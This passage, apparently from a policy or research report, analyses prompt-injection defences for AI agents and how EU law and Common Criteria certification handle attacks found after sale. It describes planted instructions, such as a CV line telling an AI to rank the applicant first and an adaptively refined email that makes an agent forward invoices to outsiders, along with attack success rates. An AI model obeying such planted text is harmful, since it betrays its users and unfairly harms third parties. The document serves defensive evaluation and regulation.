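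No wording gets around this, even one nobody has thought of yet. Ma and colleagues consider CaMeL and their own related system, ROPE, immune to rephrased attacks as long as the rules about permitted actions are correct. The protection doesn't cover what the agent writes, so a letter could still add the lemon cake recipe to the summary or lead the model to describe a poor singer as excellent.

The protection also assumes that the user's request is honest, the program works as designed, and someone writes rules that are correct and strict enough. Systems that rely on a language model for part of this job lose some of the protection. DRIFT, which uses a language model to check whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, let through 2.6% of static attacks and 6.4% of adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini.

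The main drawback is that, for many useful requests, what the agent should do depends on material it has yet to read. Ma and colleagues sorted requests into three groups. Some name the action and every detail, such as a change to a stated address. Others name the action but leave details to a document, like "pay the bill in this file", where the file contains the amount and the payee. The last group leaves even the action open, as when a user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list.

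Adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 17.3% of fully specified tasks and 54.2% of tasks that left the action open when PIGuard defended it. With Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, three of the systems that restrict actions, the success rate stayed at or below 11% in every group of tasks. These systems often kept it low by allowing the agent only to read, which is safe but prevents it from completing tasks such as the items on a to-do list.

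The researchers measured this loss by counting how many ordinary tasks the agent still completed when nobody attacked it. DRIFT reduced task completion by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and by 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5, where it fell from 70.2% to 45.6%. CaMeL gave the best protection overall but reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most 7 points. Two strict filters, PIGuard and Protect AI's, each reduced the agent's usefulness by between a quarter and a half on every model.

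Other designs put the restriction in different places. Munirathinam mentions Microsoft Research's FIDES, which labels information by how secret and how trustworthy it is, and ClawGuard, which blocks any tool call that breaks rules the user has confirmed. With all of these designs, an evaluator can examine the rules and the program that enforces them, much as a laboratory examines other security software. A mistake in the program or an overly permissive rule would undermine that examination, but a newly worded injection would not.

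He and colleagues left these systems out of their study because comparing them reliably with ordinary defences requires tasks that cannot be done without relying on untrusted material. On a test made up mostly of fully specified requests, an agent that ignores everything it reads would look both safe and useful. A company whose employees mostly ask for help with their inboxes would discover only after buying the agent that it was not useful for that work.

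## What existing rules for AI systems say about later attacks

European law will soon require some AI agents to resist attack. It also allows independent bodies to certify AI systems, and to suspend or withdraw a certificate when a system no longer meets the requirements. But most of the agents that must resist attack will not need a certificate, so there will be none to withdraw if an attack succeeds.

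Both rules come from the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex I covers AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI, such as recruitment, education and identifying people from their faces.

An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that sorts a company's mail normally is not, however much harm a prompt injection could do to the company. If an applicant hides a sentence in her CV that tells any AI system to rank her first, and the agent follows the instruction, the other applicants lose a fair chance at the job and cannot see why.

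### When an ordinary agent becomes high-risk

An agent's purpose can change without any change to its software. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels research centre CERRE, describes a company that licenses a general-purpose AI system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The company then becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all the duties of one, even though the original developer never sold the system as high-risk.

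Other cases are less clear. If a company gives all its employees a general assistant, the personnel department may use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' degrees. CERRE doubts whether this makes the company a provider of a high-risk system. An assistant with tools and some independence is even harder to classify, because it may start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it. The paper describes the present rule as poorly suited to such agents, because the rule depends on somebody deciding to use the system for a new purpose.

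Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the series, and they would benefit from a narrow reading of "high-risk". The difficulty is still real, because a prompt injection that works on the recruiting tool would probably work on the general assistant too, but the law might require only the recruiting tool to withstand it.

### The duty to resist attack

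The main rule on attacks is in Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, their protections must include measures against inputs designed to make the model err.

Article 15 does not mention prompt injection, but its wording fits it well. The applicant who hides a sentence in her CV is a third party who changes the ranking without authorisation by exploiting a weakness in the agent. If the rule covers altered photographs, a provider would struggle to argue that it excludes her CV.

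The rule also applies to attacks that appear after the sale. Article 15 requires an appropriate and consistent level of cybersecurity throughout the system's life. An agent that resisted every attack known in 2028 could therefore break the rule in 2029 without having changed. A Common Criteria certificate, by contrast, covers a product's resistance to attack only as of the day it was issued.

However, the Act does not specify how to test for any of this. It does not define how strong an attacker to test against, set a maximum acceptable attack success rate, or require adaptive attacks. Providers must report their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but they do not have to report how often attacks succeed. The employer who buys the hiring agent may therefore learn how well it ranks honest CVs without learning how it handles dishonest ones.

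Harmonised standards could add more detail. These are European technical standards that providers can follow to show that they comply, but they are late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, gives the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

The same mistake by an agent can fall under a different part of Article 15 if nobody meant to cause it. For example, an honest applicant might write "please forward this letter to the whole committee", and the agent might forward it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) separates adversarial from non-adversarial causes of unwanted changes in a model's output. The Act treats non-adversarial causes as a matter of robustness and requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. A laboratory that tested only hostile text would miss this requirement.

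### Who does the testing

For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system without an outside body, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. The exception is biometrics, such as systems that identify people from their faces. For these systems, a provider that has not fully applied a harmonised standard must go to a notified body, an independent assessor that a public authority has approved. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure for the product, which may involve an outside body.

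| | Hiring agent | Face identification system whose provider has not fully applied harmonised standards |
|---|---|---|
| Must it resist attacks? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the Act name tests against prompt injection? | No | No |
| Who tests it? | The provider | The provider; the notified body also tests it if the provider's tests are not good enough |
| What leads to a new assessment? | A substantial modification | A substantial modification, or a request to extend the certificate |
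| What can an outside body take away? | There is no certificate, but an authority can order the system off the market | The notified body can suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate |

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the provider's technical documentation and can ask for more evidence or tests. It must run its own tests only if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, so it can complete an assessment without attacking the system itself. It gets access to the trained model only if access is necessary and all other reasonable means have failed.

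Common Criteria evaluators routinely devise attacks themselves. A notified body, by contrast, could follow the procedure and still accept a provider's report of 300 failed prompt injections, although it would learn little about how the system handles an attacker who adapts. A well-informed body should not be satisfied with such a report, and the procedure gives it all the power it needs to seek better evidence.

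The certificate must identify the provider and the system, give the conclusions of the examination and state any conditions for its validity. It does not have to state how strong an attacker the system withstood, so there is no certified level to compare with a new attack's score.

The European Union has begun to prepare notified bodies to assess agents. Its 2026 amendments list the kinds of technology a body can apply for approval to assess, and one entry covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". But the only Annex III uses on that list are biometric, so the entry does not yet apply to the hiring agent. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses without a new law, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

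### A changed system and a changed attacker

A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance. *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example, and also counts a change of purpose.

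If somebody publishes a sentence that reliably fools the hiring agent, Article 43 of the AI Act requires no new assessment, because the agent itself has not changed. The provider still has to restore the agent's resilience under Article 15, but no procedure obliges anyone to test whether the provider has succeeded. The Act thus has an equivalent of re-evaluation but no clear equivalent of re-assessment, the Common Criteria procedure used when a new attack appears and the product has not changed.

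Repairing the system may lead to a new assessment, even though the attack itself does not. The repair will often involve retraining the model or adding a filter, and whether that counts as a substantial modification depends partly on what the provider wrote in its first assessment. For systems that keep learning after they are sold, Article 43 expressly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance. For other systems, the definition of substantial modification has a similar effect because it excludes any change planned in the first assessment.

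CERRE points out that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broad to make the first assessment. A provider could announce that it will retrain the agent every month against newly discovered injections. This would help security because fixes would not have to wait for paperwork. But a vaguely worded plan could also cover changes that make the agent easier to attack, and no outsider reviews the plan beforehand if the system is self-assessed.

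The most important change for an agent is probably a new underlying model. The paper considers a recruitment system whose supplier replaces the model with a newer version, and concludes that whether this requires a new assessment depends on whether the first one anticipated the change. On security grounds the rule ought to be stricter, because a result for one model does not reliably carry over to another, as the tests of PIGuard showed.

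A system can also become less safe when another system that supplies its inputs changes. CERRE describes a hospital in which one AI system estimates how risky an operation is, and others use the estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic and to decide when to raise an alarm. An update improves the first system's estimates for elderly patients. The update may not be substantial, but nobody has validated the alarm system on the new estimates, and it may perform worse.

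Agents that pass text to each other have the same problem. Suppose a second agent summarises CVs for the hiring agent and removes any instructions in them. If an update makes the second agent quote the CVs in full, the hiring agent becomes easier to attack, and its provider may not know about the update.

Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, when a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell that company about known limitations and ways the system fails, and give it the access needed for testing. The provider is exempt if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The amendments do not make clear whether a provider must also pass on weaknesses it discovers years later, which would be the more useful information for prompt injection.

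### Suspension and withdrawal

For the systems that do have certificates, the European Commission's *Article 44* limits validity to four years for the uses in Annex III and five for regulated products. The provider can ask for extensions of the same length, each of which requires a re-assessment. Four years is a long time for a system built on a language model. Anthropic released several versions of its Opus model within a year, and attack success rates differed considerably between them.

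If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, in proportion to the problem. The provider can avoid this by correcting the fault within a deadline the notified body sets. The body must give reasons, and the provider can appeal.

The Act lets a notified body restrict a certificate, a useful option that the EUCC lacks and that would suit agents well. If a new attack makes an agent send confidential data to strangers, the notified body could limit the certificate to a version that can read mail but not send it. This would remove most of the attack's effect while letting customers keep most of the product. The Act does not describe restrictions in detail, so this is only one possible use of them.

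This rule applies only once a notified body finds a problem, and the body has no duty to search for new attacks on the systems it has certified. It must carry out periodic audits to check that the provider follows its approved procedures, but retesting the system is optional. It might learn of an attack from the press or from the provider. The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how to do so.

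After a suspension or withdrawal, the notified body must inform the authority that supervises it, according to Springlex's *Article 45 Information obligations of notified bodies*, an unofficial copy of the law. Under the EUCC, the certificate holder must also notify purchasers of a suspension.

The hiring agent has no certificate, so any outside pressure has to come from a public authority, normally a national one. If the same company or group of companies makes both the agent and the model inside it, the AI Office in Brussels is responsible instead, except in fields such as the courts and critical infrastructure.

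The AI Office has strong formal powers. Under the 2026 amendments, it can act on a complaint, appoint independent experts to help it, and order a provider to give it access to the system. It can also have the system withdrawn from the market and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the provider complies. It must publish its decisions on non-compliance.

For a researcher who has broken an agent, this route is in one respect better than the CCRA rules, because the provider does not decide whether a review takes place. But the AI Office does not have to open an investigation. When a national authority asks it to look into a case, it has up to four months to say whether it will.

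### Dates that leave older agents out

The duty to resist attack does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but the European Union moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The articles on certificates are in another part of the Act and kept its general starting date of 2 August 2026. The rules for withdrawing certificates will therefore take effect more than a year before the requirements that the certificates are about.

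Systems already on the market when the duty starts are exempt until their design changes significantly. A system qualifies if the provider sold at least one unit of the same type and model before that date. For example, if a company first sells its hiring agent in November 2027 and a researcher successfully attacks it in February 2028, the company can keep selling the same agent, and Article 15 does not apply to it. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

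This exemption could discourage repairs, although the legislators do not discuss the possibility. The agent stays exempt if the company leaves the weakness alone. Rebuilding the agent to separate trusted from untrusted text is probably the better defence, but it may change the design significantly, and the agent would then have to meet every high-risk requirement. Adding a small filter would avoid those requirements more easily but would very likely protect the agent less well. The amendments do not specify whether a new model counts as a significant change. If it does, many agents will lose the exemption anyway when their makers replace the model.

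### Certificates borrowed from cybersecurity law

A provider can also show that a system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 with a certificate from a scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act. Under *Article 42*, the certified system is presumed to comply, but only as far as the certificate covers those requirements, and only if the scheme's references have been published in the EU's Official Journal.

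The EUCC is a scheme under that Act, so the two bodies of rules connect here. A certificate for the encryption module in a hiring agent would support a claim that stored CVs are safe from theft, but not a claim that the agent ignores instructions inside them. To support the second claim, the security target would have to name prompt injection as a threat and the laboratory would have to test for it.

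Even with a certificate of that kind, a provider would have to meet the AI Act's separate requirements on robustness and accuracy. A recital of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, makes clear that the presumption does not affect them. The provider would therefore still have to address errors such as the agent wrongly forwarding the honest letter.

The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most hardware and software that can connect to a network, already provided a second route. The 2026 amendments restated this route in the AI Act to make it easier to find. The Cyber Resilience Act deals with later attacks more directly than the AI Act does. Manufacturers must repair vulnerabilities without delay during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, they have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first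 warning within 24 hours. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027.

According to the European Union, an agent that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. The manufacturer signs this declaration, and for ordinary software no outside body has to check the product first. For certain more sensitive products that the AI Act would leave to self-assessment, a recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya applies the Cyber Resilience Act's assessment rules, which can be stricter.

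It is unclear how a law about repairing vulnerabilities applies to prompt injection. The law requires products to enter the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, but participants in the Gray Swan competition broke every model they attacked. A strict reading might therefore keep all agents off the market. The more workable reading relies on the manufacturer's required risk assessment. Under this reading, a particular sentence that reliably defeats the agent would be a vulnerability to repair, while the general tendency of language models to follow planted text would be a risk to reduce, for instance by restricting the agent's actions. The regulation does not make this distinction itself.

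The Cyber Resilience Act may also not cover some agents. It regulates products, which Springlex's *Annex VIII Conformity assessment procedures* describes as software or hardware together with its remote data processing. An agent that customers reach only through a website may count as a service rather than a product.

In January 2026, the Commission proposed a new version of the Cybersecurity Act, on which the EUCC is based. DIGITALEUROPE's *Cybersecurity Act review* (2026) welcomes the proposal on behalf of the technology industry, because it would let companies use certificates more widely to prove that they comply with EU law and would speed up the creation of new schemes. Creating schemes faster would matter for agents, since nobody can use Article 42 to prove resistance to prompt injection until a scheme tests for it.

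The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2* lists AI among the technologies that are changing both attack and defence. A progress note from the Council of the EU (2026) records that the Parliament had appointed Markéta Gregorová to lead its work on the text and that an advisory committee had given its opinion on 29 April. The AI Act's existing presumption does not depend on the outcome.

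### Approved procedures and tested systems

Annex VII of the AI Act requires two separate decisions by a notified body. It approves the provider's quality management system, which is the set of procedures the company uses to design, test and monitor its products. It also certifies the technical documentation of a particular AI system. The periodic audits that follow, however, are about the procedures.

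A company can follow excellent procedures and still sell an agent that a new attack defeats. Auditors might find that it tests every release, records every complaint and repairs faults within a week. These findings would be useful, since such a company will probably respond well to an attack, but they would not show the buyer how often attacks on the current version succeed. An agent might also do very well in one laboratory test even though its maker has no plan for the next attack.

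Much of the other work on AI security also concerns what companies do. In its 2025 baseline requirements for AI models and systems, ETSI asks developers to test a system before release and to treat a major update as a new version that needs new security tests. As in the AI Act, the trigger is a change to the system. The requirements also don't create a certificate that could be suspended if an attack succeeds. NIST was at an earlier stage in January 2026, when its CAISI asked the public for information on how to secure AI agents.

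AIUC-1, a private standard launched in 2025 for AI agents, comes closer to certifying a particular system. Certification combines a review of the company's controls with attacks on the agent, including prompt injections. The certificate lasts a year, and the company must have the agent retested at least every three months to keep it.

Three months is far shorter than the four years the AI Act allows. But frequent testing helps only if the attacks change. A buyer should therefore ask who writes the attacks and whether they adapt them to the agent, as well as when the last test took place.

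## Applying the certificate rules to an AI agent

A developer could in principle apply for a European certificate for an AI agent today. The protection profiles the European Commission listed in December 2025 cover passports, payment terminals and similar devices, but no AI systems. However, the EUCC also accepts a security target that a developer writes for its own product. The developer would still have to persuade a laboratory and a certification body that the usual methods can test an agent. Several groups are working on that problem.

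### Proposals for evaluating AI

*Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022), a survey by Sun and colleagues, named AI among the technologies the standard needed to cover. On 3 February 2026, ISO/IEC began a project to adapt the standard to AI. According to ISO, the planned document 26160 will give notes on applying the existing assurance requirements and evaluators' work steps to AI. It also considers a new class of security requirements specific to AI. A working group has prepared a draft, but the project is still at an early stage.

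The International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC), held in Rome in autumn 2026, had several talks on the subject. In one, summarised in ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), Ilyes Azouani of the French laboratory CLR Labs presented a modular protection profile for systems based on machine learning. He proposes ordinary vulnerability analysis and penetration testing directed at the AI-specific assets defined in a draft European standard (prEN 18282), whereas most current work tries to exploit the model itself. The programme also lists a French proposal from the certification body ANSSI and the laboratory Serma for evaluating products that contain AI, and a talk on compliance for systems with language models.

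Patel (2026), in *SoK*, explains why the usual methods may not work. When he evaluated network and server products at an American laboratory, much of his work was checking lists. If a security target claims twelve encryption methods, the evaluator tries each one and may find that the device offers only nine. A machine-learning component has no such list, because it learned its behaviour from data and people discover its failures by experiment. Patel doesn't know what a security requirement for such a component should assert. He is reasoning from the structure of the standard, not from experience evaluating AI.

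Neither the CCRA rules nor the EUCC mentions prompt injection. The hypothetical case below uses the real rules, but their application to an agent and the scores are inferences. The retesting scheme described after the case is a suggestion.

### An email agent and its boundary

A company sells an agent that reads a user's incoming mail, drafts replies and sends them. Customers install the agent, including its model, on their own servers. The security target claims that no text in an incoming message can make the agent send mail from the user's mailbox to anyone the user has not chosen. The target of evaluation has five parts.

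| Part | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|
| Model | One version, identified by a digital fingerprint of its files |
| Instructions | The developer's standing instructions, word for word |
| Tools | Searching the mailbox, reading attachments, drafting and sending |
| Permissions | The agent may send to any address without asking the user |
| Filter | One version of a program that screens incoming text for attacks |

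All five belong inside the boundary, because a change to any of them can change the result of an attack. tairc's *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual* likewise recommends a versioned description of the complete system before testing starts, since a model's name identifies only part of that system.

A developer might prefer to leave the model outside the boundary and treat it as part of the product's environment. Under the CCDB's rules, a change to software outside the boundary is probably minor if the interface stays the same. The developer could then replace the model with a completely different one and keep the certificate, because both models take in text and return text. The European definition of a major change is better here because it includes any change in the product's environment that may harm the assurance. Patel warns more generally that a developer can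 leave an evaluation covering very little by assigning one function after another to the environment, even if each assignment looks reasonable.

The developer applies for EAL1, the lowest package, which includes AVA_VAN level 1. The laboratory sends the agent 1,000 planted messages from public collections. None succeeds, and the certification body issues a five-year certificate on 1 March 2027. The true success rate for attacks of the kinds tested could still be as high as 0.3%.

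A careful laboratory would have tested further, even at level 1. Evaluators at that level must search public sources for possible weaknesses, and it is easy to find published studies of adaptive attacks that describe how filters of this type fail and how to write messages that get past them. The certificate therefore rests on a poor evaluation, though a laboratory used to testing from lists could easily have carried it out in good faith.

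### The attack scores almost nothing

A security researcher buys a copy of the agent and sends it messages for nine days, using a language model to revise the text after each failure. The final message looks like a notice from the customer's accounts department and makes the agent forward recent invoices to an outside address in six out of ten attempts. On 3 May 2027 she sends the message to the developer and publishes it.

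The table uses the evaluation manual's general points scale to rate her attack. It also includes a harder version, in which an expert needs a month and a copy of the standing instructions that the developer supplies only under a non-disclosure agreement.

| Factor | Researcher's search | Expert's harder search | Anyone, after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to two weeks: 2 | Up to one month: 4 | Under a day: 0 |
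| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited, on her own copy: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 5 | 13 | 0 |
| AVA_VAN levels still met | None | 1 and 2 | None |

If the laboratory had found the researcher's attack by the day the certificate was issued, the agent would have failed at every level. The expert's attack would have counted as a residual vulnerability at level 1. After publication the two attacks no longer differ in this way, because anyone can copy the text of either attack into an email.

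Even after the attack program appeared, a thief still had to get hold of the encrypted drive and buy measuring equipment. An attack on an AI agent that consists of text presents no such obstacles once it is public. A high certification score for an agent therefore reflects how long an attack might stay secret, and gives little indication of how the agent will fare once the attack is published.

The scale also has no row for how often an attack works. Suppose the researcher's message succeeded only once in 200 attempts. If the attempts are independent, an attacker needs about 598 messages for a 95% chance of at least one success:

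1 − (1 − 0.005)⁵⁹⁸ ≈ 0.95

A simple program can send 598 emails in an afternoon, so elapsed time still scores 0. The score would be higher if the product limited attempts. For example, if the agent noticed each failed attack and ignored all outside mail for the rest of the day, 598 attempts would take about 20 months. Anything over six months scores 19 points, so the agent would meet levels 1 to 3 without any change to the model.

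Evaluators could use the lockout to convert a success rate into points, but only if the agent recognises failed attempts and the attacker cannot rehearse on a copy of it. The lockout would also let anyone stop a company's incoming mail by sending one clumsy attack every morning, so few customers would want it in this form.

### Under the CCRA rules

Nobody is required to act on 3 May. The researcher cannot request a re-assessment, and the CCDB sets no deadline for the developer to request one. If the developer does nothing, the certificate can stay on the public list until March 2032, and customers will learn of the attack from the researcher or the press, if at all.

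If the developer does ask for a re-assessment, the laboratory that sent the 1,000 messages repeats its vulnerability analysis against the original security target. It confirms that the attack works, so the result is negative. If the developer lets the certification body publish the report, the certificate keeps its expiry date, and the level the agent now reaches must become public. The agent no longer reaches any level, so the entry would have to list a valid level 1 certificate and state that the agent doesn't meet level 1. If the developer keeps the report private, the certificate moves to the archive, and customers can see that it has ended but not why.

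A more attractive option for the developer is to add a filter rule that blocks the published message and ask for maintenance, the procedure for minor changes. Since the CCDB treats even new source code as a minor change at EAL1, a certification body could also accept a new filter rule, and arguably a retrained model. The body would then list the repaired agent under the old certificate without any laboratory having attacked it, even though a reworded message might work as well as before.

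The certification body can refuse and insist on a re-evaluation, though the CCDB's general rules do not require it to. It probably should, since the examples of minor changes come from products in which a small correction usually has a small effect.

### Under the European rules

Suppose the agent has an EUCC certificate. The developer must record the researcher's message and analyse its effect on the certificate in an "appropriate" time, which should be a matter of days for a published text that anyone can send. Because the score is 0, the developer cannot call the weakness residual. It has to report to the certification body or the national authority without undue delay and explain whether it can repair the weakness.

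The answer depends on how the developer describes the vulnerability:

- If the vulnerability is this one message, a filter rule repairs it in an afternoon.
- If it is the model's tendency to follow instructions in its mail, nobody knows how to remove it completely, and the certification body must withdraw the certificate.
- If it is that an incoming message can cause mail to leave the company, the developer can repair it by taking away the agent's permission to send without asking.

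The last description is the most useful because it follows the claim in the security target. The evaluation manual already requires evaluators to record which security requirement an attack violates. A certification body that held the developer to the violated requirement could reject a repair that only blocks a particular wording, without having to conclude that no agent can be repaired.

Suppose the certification body suspends the certificate on 10 May. The suspension can run from 11 May to 21 June, or longer if the national authority agrees. The developer must notify purchasers and publish the reasons, so customers learn that something is wrong and can turn off the agent's sending function themselves. If the certification body does not suspend the certificate, customers learn nothing through the scheme while the developer works on the repair.

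Repairing an exploitable vulnerability is a major change, so the laboratory has to re-evaluate the new version. If the original certificate covers a patch procedure and the vulnerability counts as critical, the developer can install the patch immediately. It must send the laboratory a copy within five working days, counted from the day after installation, so the copy of a patch installed on 18 May is due by 25 May. The laboratory has no deadline.

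If the laboratory then only repeats its 1,000 messages and adds the new one, the agent will pass and the developer can expect a new certificate. The European rules make people act sooner than the CCRA rules do, but they leave the quality of the new test to the laboratory and the certification body. The scheme's documents on attack methods give laboratories more guidance for chips, but there are no equivalent documents for agents.

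### With frequent adaptive retests

A scheme designed for agents could require the laboratory to look for new attacks before anyone reports one. For example, certificates could last six months, and each month the laboratory would spend 40 hours and a fixed amount of computing on new attacks, revising them in response to the agent's behaviour. If somebody reported a credible attack, the laboratory would have to test it within five working days, and the certification body would have to publish the result within two more.

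Here the laboratory has until 10 May to confirm the researcher's message. By 12 May the public entry states that an outsider with no special skill can make the agent send email to a stranger, and that customers can prevent this by requiring the user to approve each email. The entry does not include the text of the researcher's message. The developer makes approval compulsory, and the laboratory spends its next 40 hours trying to bypass the approval requirement.

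| | CCRA rules | EUCC | Invented retesting scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act first | Nobody; the developer may | The developer | The laboratory |
| First fixed deadline | None | None for the analysis | 10 May |
| What users know by 12 May | Possibly nothing from the scheme | The reasons for a suspension, if there is one and the developer has sent its notice | Which action is unsafe and how to prevent it |
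| New test after a repair | None if the change counts as minor | Re-evaluation, with no deadline for the laboratory | Part of the next monthly test |

The retesting scheme would very likely have caught the weakness earlier. The researcher worked for nine days with ordinary tools, and the laboratory would have made at least one serious attempt before issuing the certificate. The scheme might still have missed this particular message, in which case its advantage is the short delay between the report and the public warning.

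The scheme would also require more work. Each certified agent would take forty hours a month, roughly a quarter of one evaluator's time, before any reports arrive. A laboratory with ten evaluators could look after about 40 agents if it did no other work.

### Hosted agents

In the case so far, customers install the agent themselves, but many agents run on the seller's computers and use a model that the seller rents from another company. The European Commission limits the EUCC to products and their documentation, so an agent that customers can use only through a website may fall outside the scheme. Patel points out that customers of such a service have no evaluated configuration to install, since the seller runs the only copy and keeps changing it.

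People in the Common Criteria community are working on certificates for services. ICCC's 2025 programme included talks on evaluating cloud services, and the 2026 programme had one on databases that the supplier runs for its customers. Unlike a database supplier, which usually decides when to update its own software, the seller of an agent may not decide when the agent's model changes.

If the supplier replaces the model, the seller is then offering a different product from the one tested, perhaps without knowing it. Under the EUCC, the seller has promised to sell only products "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory examined. It could keep that promise only with a contract that fixes the model version and guarantees notice before the supplier retires it. The seller could also run a set of standard requests every day and compare the answers with old ones. This would reveal a large change,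 but a model can become easier to attack while still answering ordinary requests as before.

A card maker can already build on a separately certified chip, but certifying an AI agent's model separately would work less well. A chip's resistance to power measurements depends largely on the chip itself, whereas a model's resistance to planted text varies with the instructions, tools and filter around it. The laboratory would therefore still have to attack each finished agent.

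A seller must also monitor vulnerability reports about the components its certified product depends on. For an agent, these ought to include reports about its model, even if they concern another company's agent, because an attack on one agent may well work on another with the same model.

### Replacing the pass with a rate

Every model in the Gray Swan competition would fail if the rule that a single successful attack fails a product were applied strictly. A scheme for agents could instead set a maximum attack success rate, as programmes for fingerprint sensors do, but its designers would have to decide what to count.

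Counting single messages invites the mistake of treating 1,000 similar messages as 1,000 independent tests. It would be better to count campaigns. In one campaign, an attacker with a fixed budget tries to make the agent perform one forbidden action, and the laboratory records only whether he succeeds before the budget runs out. If 59 independent campaigns all fail, the laboratory can be 95% confident that such a campaign succeeds less than 5% of the time:

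0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

A customer can understand this figure without knowing how many messages the attacker sent, and it remains correct when the messages within a campaign resemble one another. Producing it requires 59 campaigns that differ in their tasks and in the people or methods used. At 40 hours each, they would take 2,360 hours, more than a year's work for one person, so laboratories would have to automate most of them. The result would apply to automated attackers of that kind, and human attackers might do better.

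### What the certificate should cover

A certificate for limits on the agent's actions would be easier to defend than one for the model's judgement. Suppose a separate program checks every outgoing message and sends it only if the user has typed the recipient's address or approved the message. The researcher's text may still fool the model, but the program will block any message that meets neither condition. According to tairc, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends safeguards that restrict an agent's actions without relying on a language model.

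Evaluators can list such a program's rules, test each one and look for ways around it, which solves much of Patel's problem with requirements for learned components. The points scale also works again, because an attacker has to find a flaw in ordinary software. Azouani's plan to use traditional penetration testing seems most convincing for this part of an agent.

The certificate would guarantee less than some customers want. As with CaMeL, planted text could still distort what the agent writes, including a reply that a busy user approves without reading. Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* reports that the BSI is similarly modest, advising that countermeasures can make attacks harder or reduce the damage. The security target should list the remaining risks, and the certification report should repeat them where a buyer will see them.

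When an attack does succeed, the certification body needs something more precise than "valid" or "withdrawn". The email agent has no lower AVA_VAN level to publish, but the certification body could publish a separate result for each harmful action:

| Action | Result on 12 May |
|---|---|
| Sending mail to a stranger | Anyone can cause it with a published text |
| Deleting mail | No success in the laboratory's last 59 campaigns |
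| Sending mail after the user's approval has become compulsory | Test in progress |

The EUCC allows a new certificate to be issued with a different scope, which might cover the agent only with automatic sending switched off. Patel would like certificates in general to include more than a single verdict, including a description of the tested configuration that a computer can check. He adds that getting buyers to read it may be the difficult part.

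His suggestion for network devices would suit agents too. He wants each device to have a command that reports whether it is still in its certified configuration. A similar command for an agent could report its model version, permissions and the date of its last adaptive test. An administrator who had given the agent a new tool would see at once that the certificate no longer applied.

A short validity period limits how long an outdated certificate lasts if nothing else leads to its withdrawal. The email agent could stay on the list for 58 months after the attack with a five-year certificate, but only four months with a six-month one. But an expiry date does nothing in the first week, when the published text is most dangerous. The scheme should therefore also require a new test after events such as a new model version, an added tool or permission, or a published attack on a similar agent.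 A change of model should always require a new test, even if the developer considers it an improvement.

### Would any agent keep its certificate?

If a certificate claimed that an agent never follows planted instructions, and laboratories tested that claim properly, probably no agent would keep the certificate for long. A scheme that withdraws every certificate stops being useful, because buyers can no longer tell a careful developer from a careless one and developers have no reason to pay for the next test. A certificate that every agent can hold would arguably be worse, since buyers ought to know that agents sometimes follow planted instructions.

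This is a good argument against certifying the model's judgement with a single verdict. It is much weaker against certifying restrictions on the agent's actions, because rewording an attack doesn't defeat a correctly written program that enforces them. Some agents would lose those certificates too, but developers can repair a faulty program or rule, as they do in other software.

Frequent releases are a harder problem. If a re-evaluation takes twelve weeks and the developer releases a new model every four weeks, three newer versions will have appeared by the time the laboratory finishes. Customers must then choose between the tested agent and the current one, which may resist attacks better. Patel describes two ways of certifying software that changes continuously, and considers neither ready for use. A certification body could approve the process that produces the versions and test a sample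 of them, or it could certify a small, stable core and let the rest change.

The stable core looks more promising for agents. The program that enforces permissions may change only a few times a year, so a laboratory can evaluate it thoroughly. Each new model would get only an automated adaptive test before release, lasting perhaps a few days. The certificate would keep its claim about permissions across model versions and show a separate, dated result for each model. An automated test will miss attacks that a skilled person would find, so the model results deserve much less trust than the claim about permissions. The approach would also not help with agents that have to act freely to be useful.

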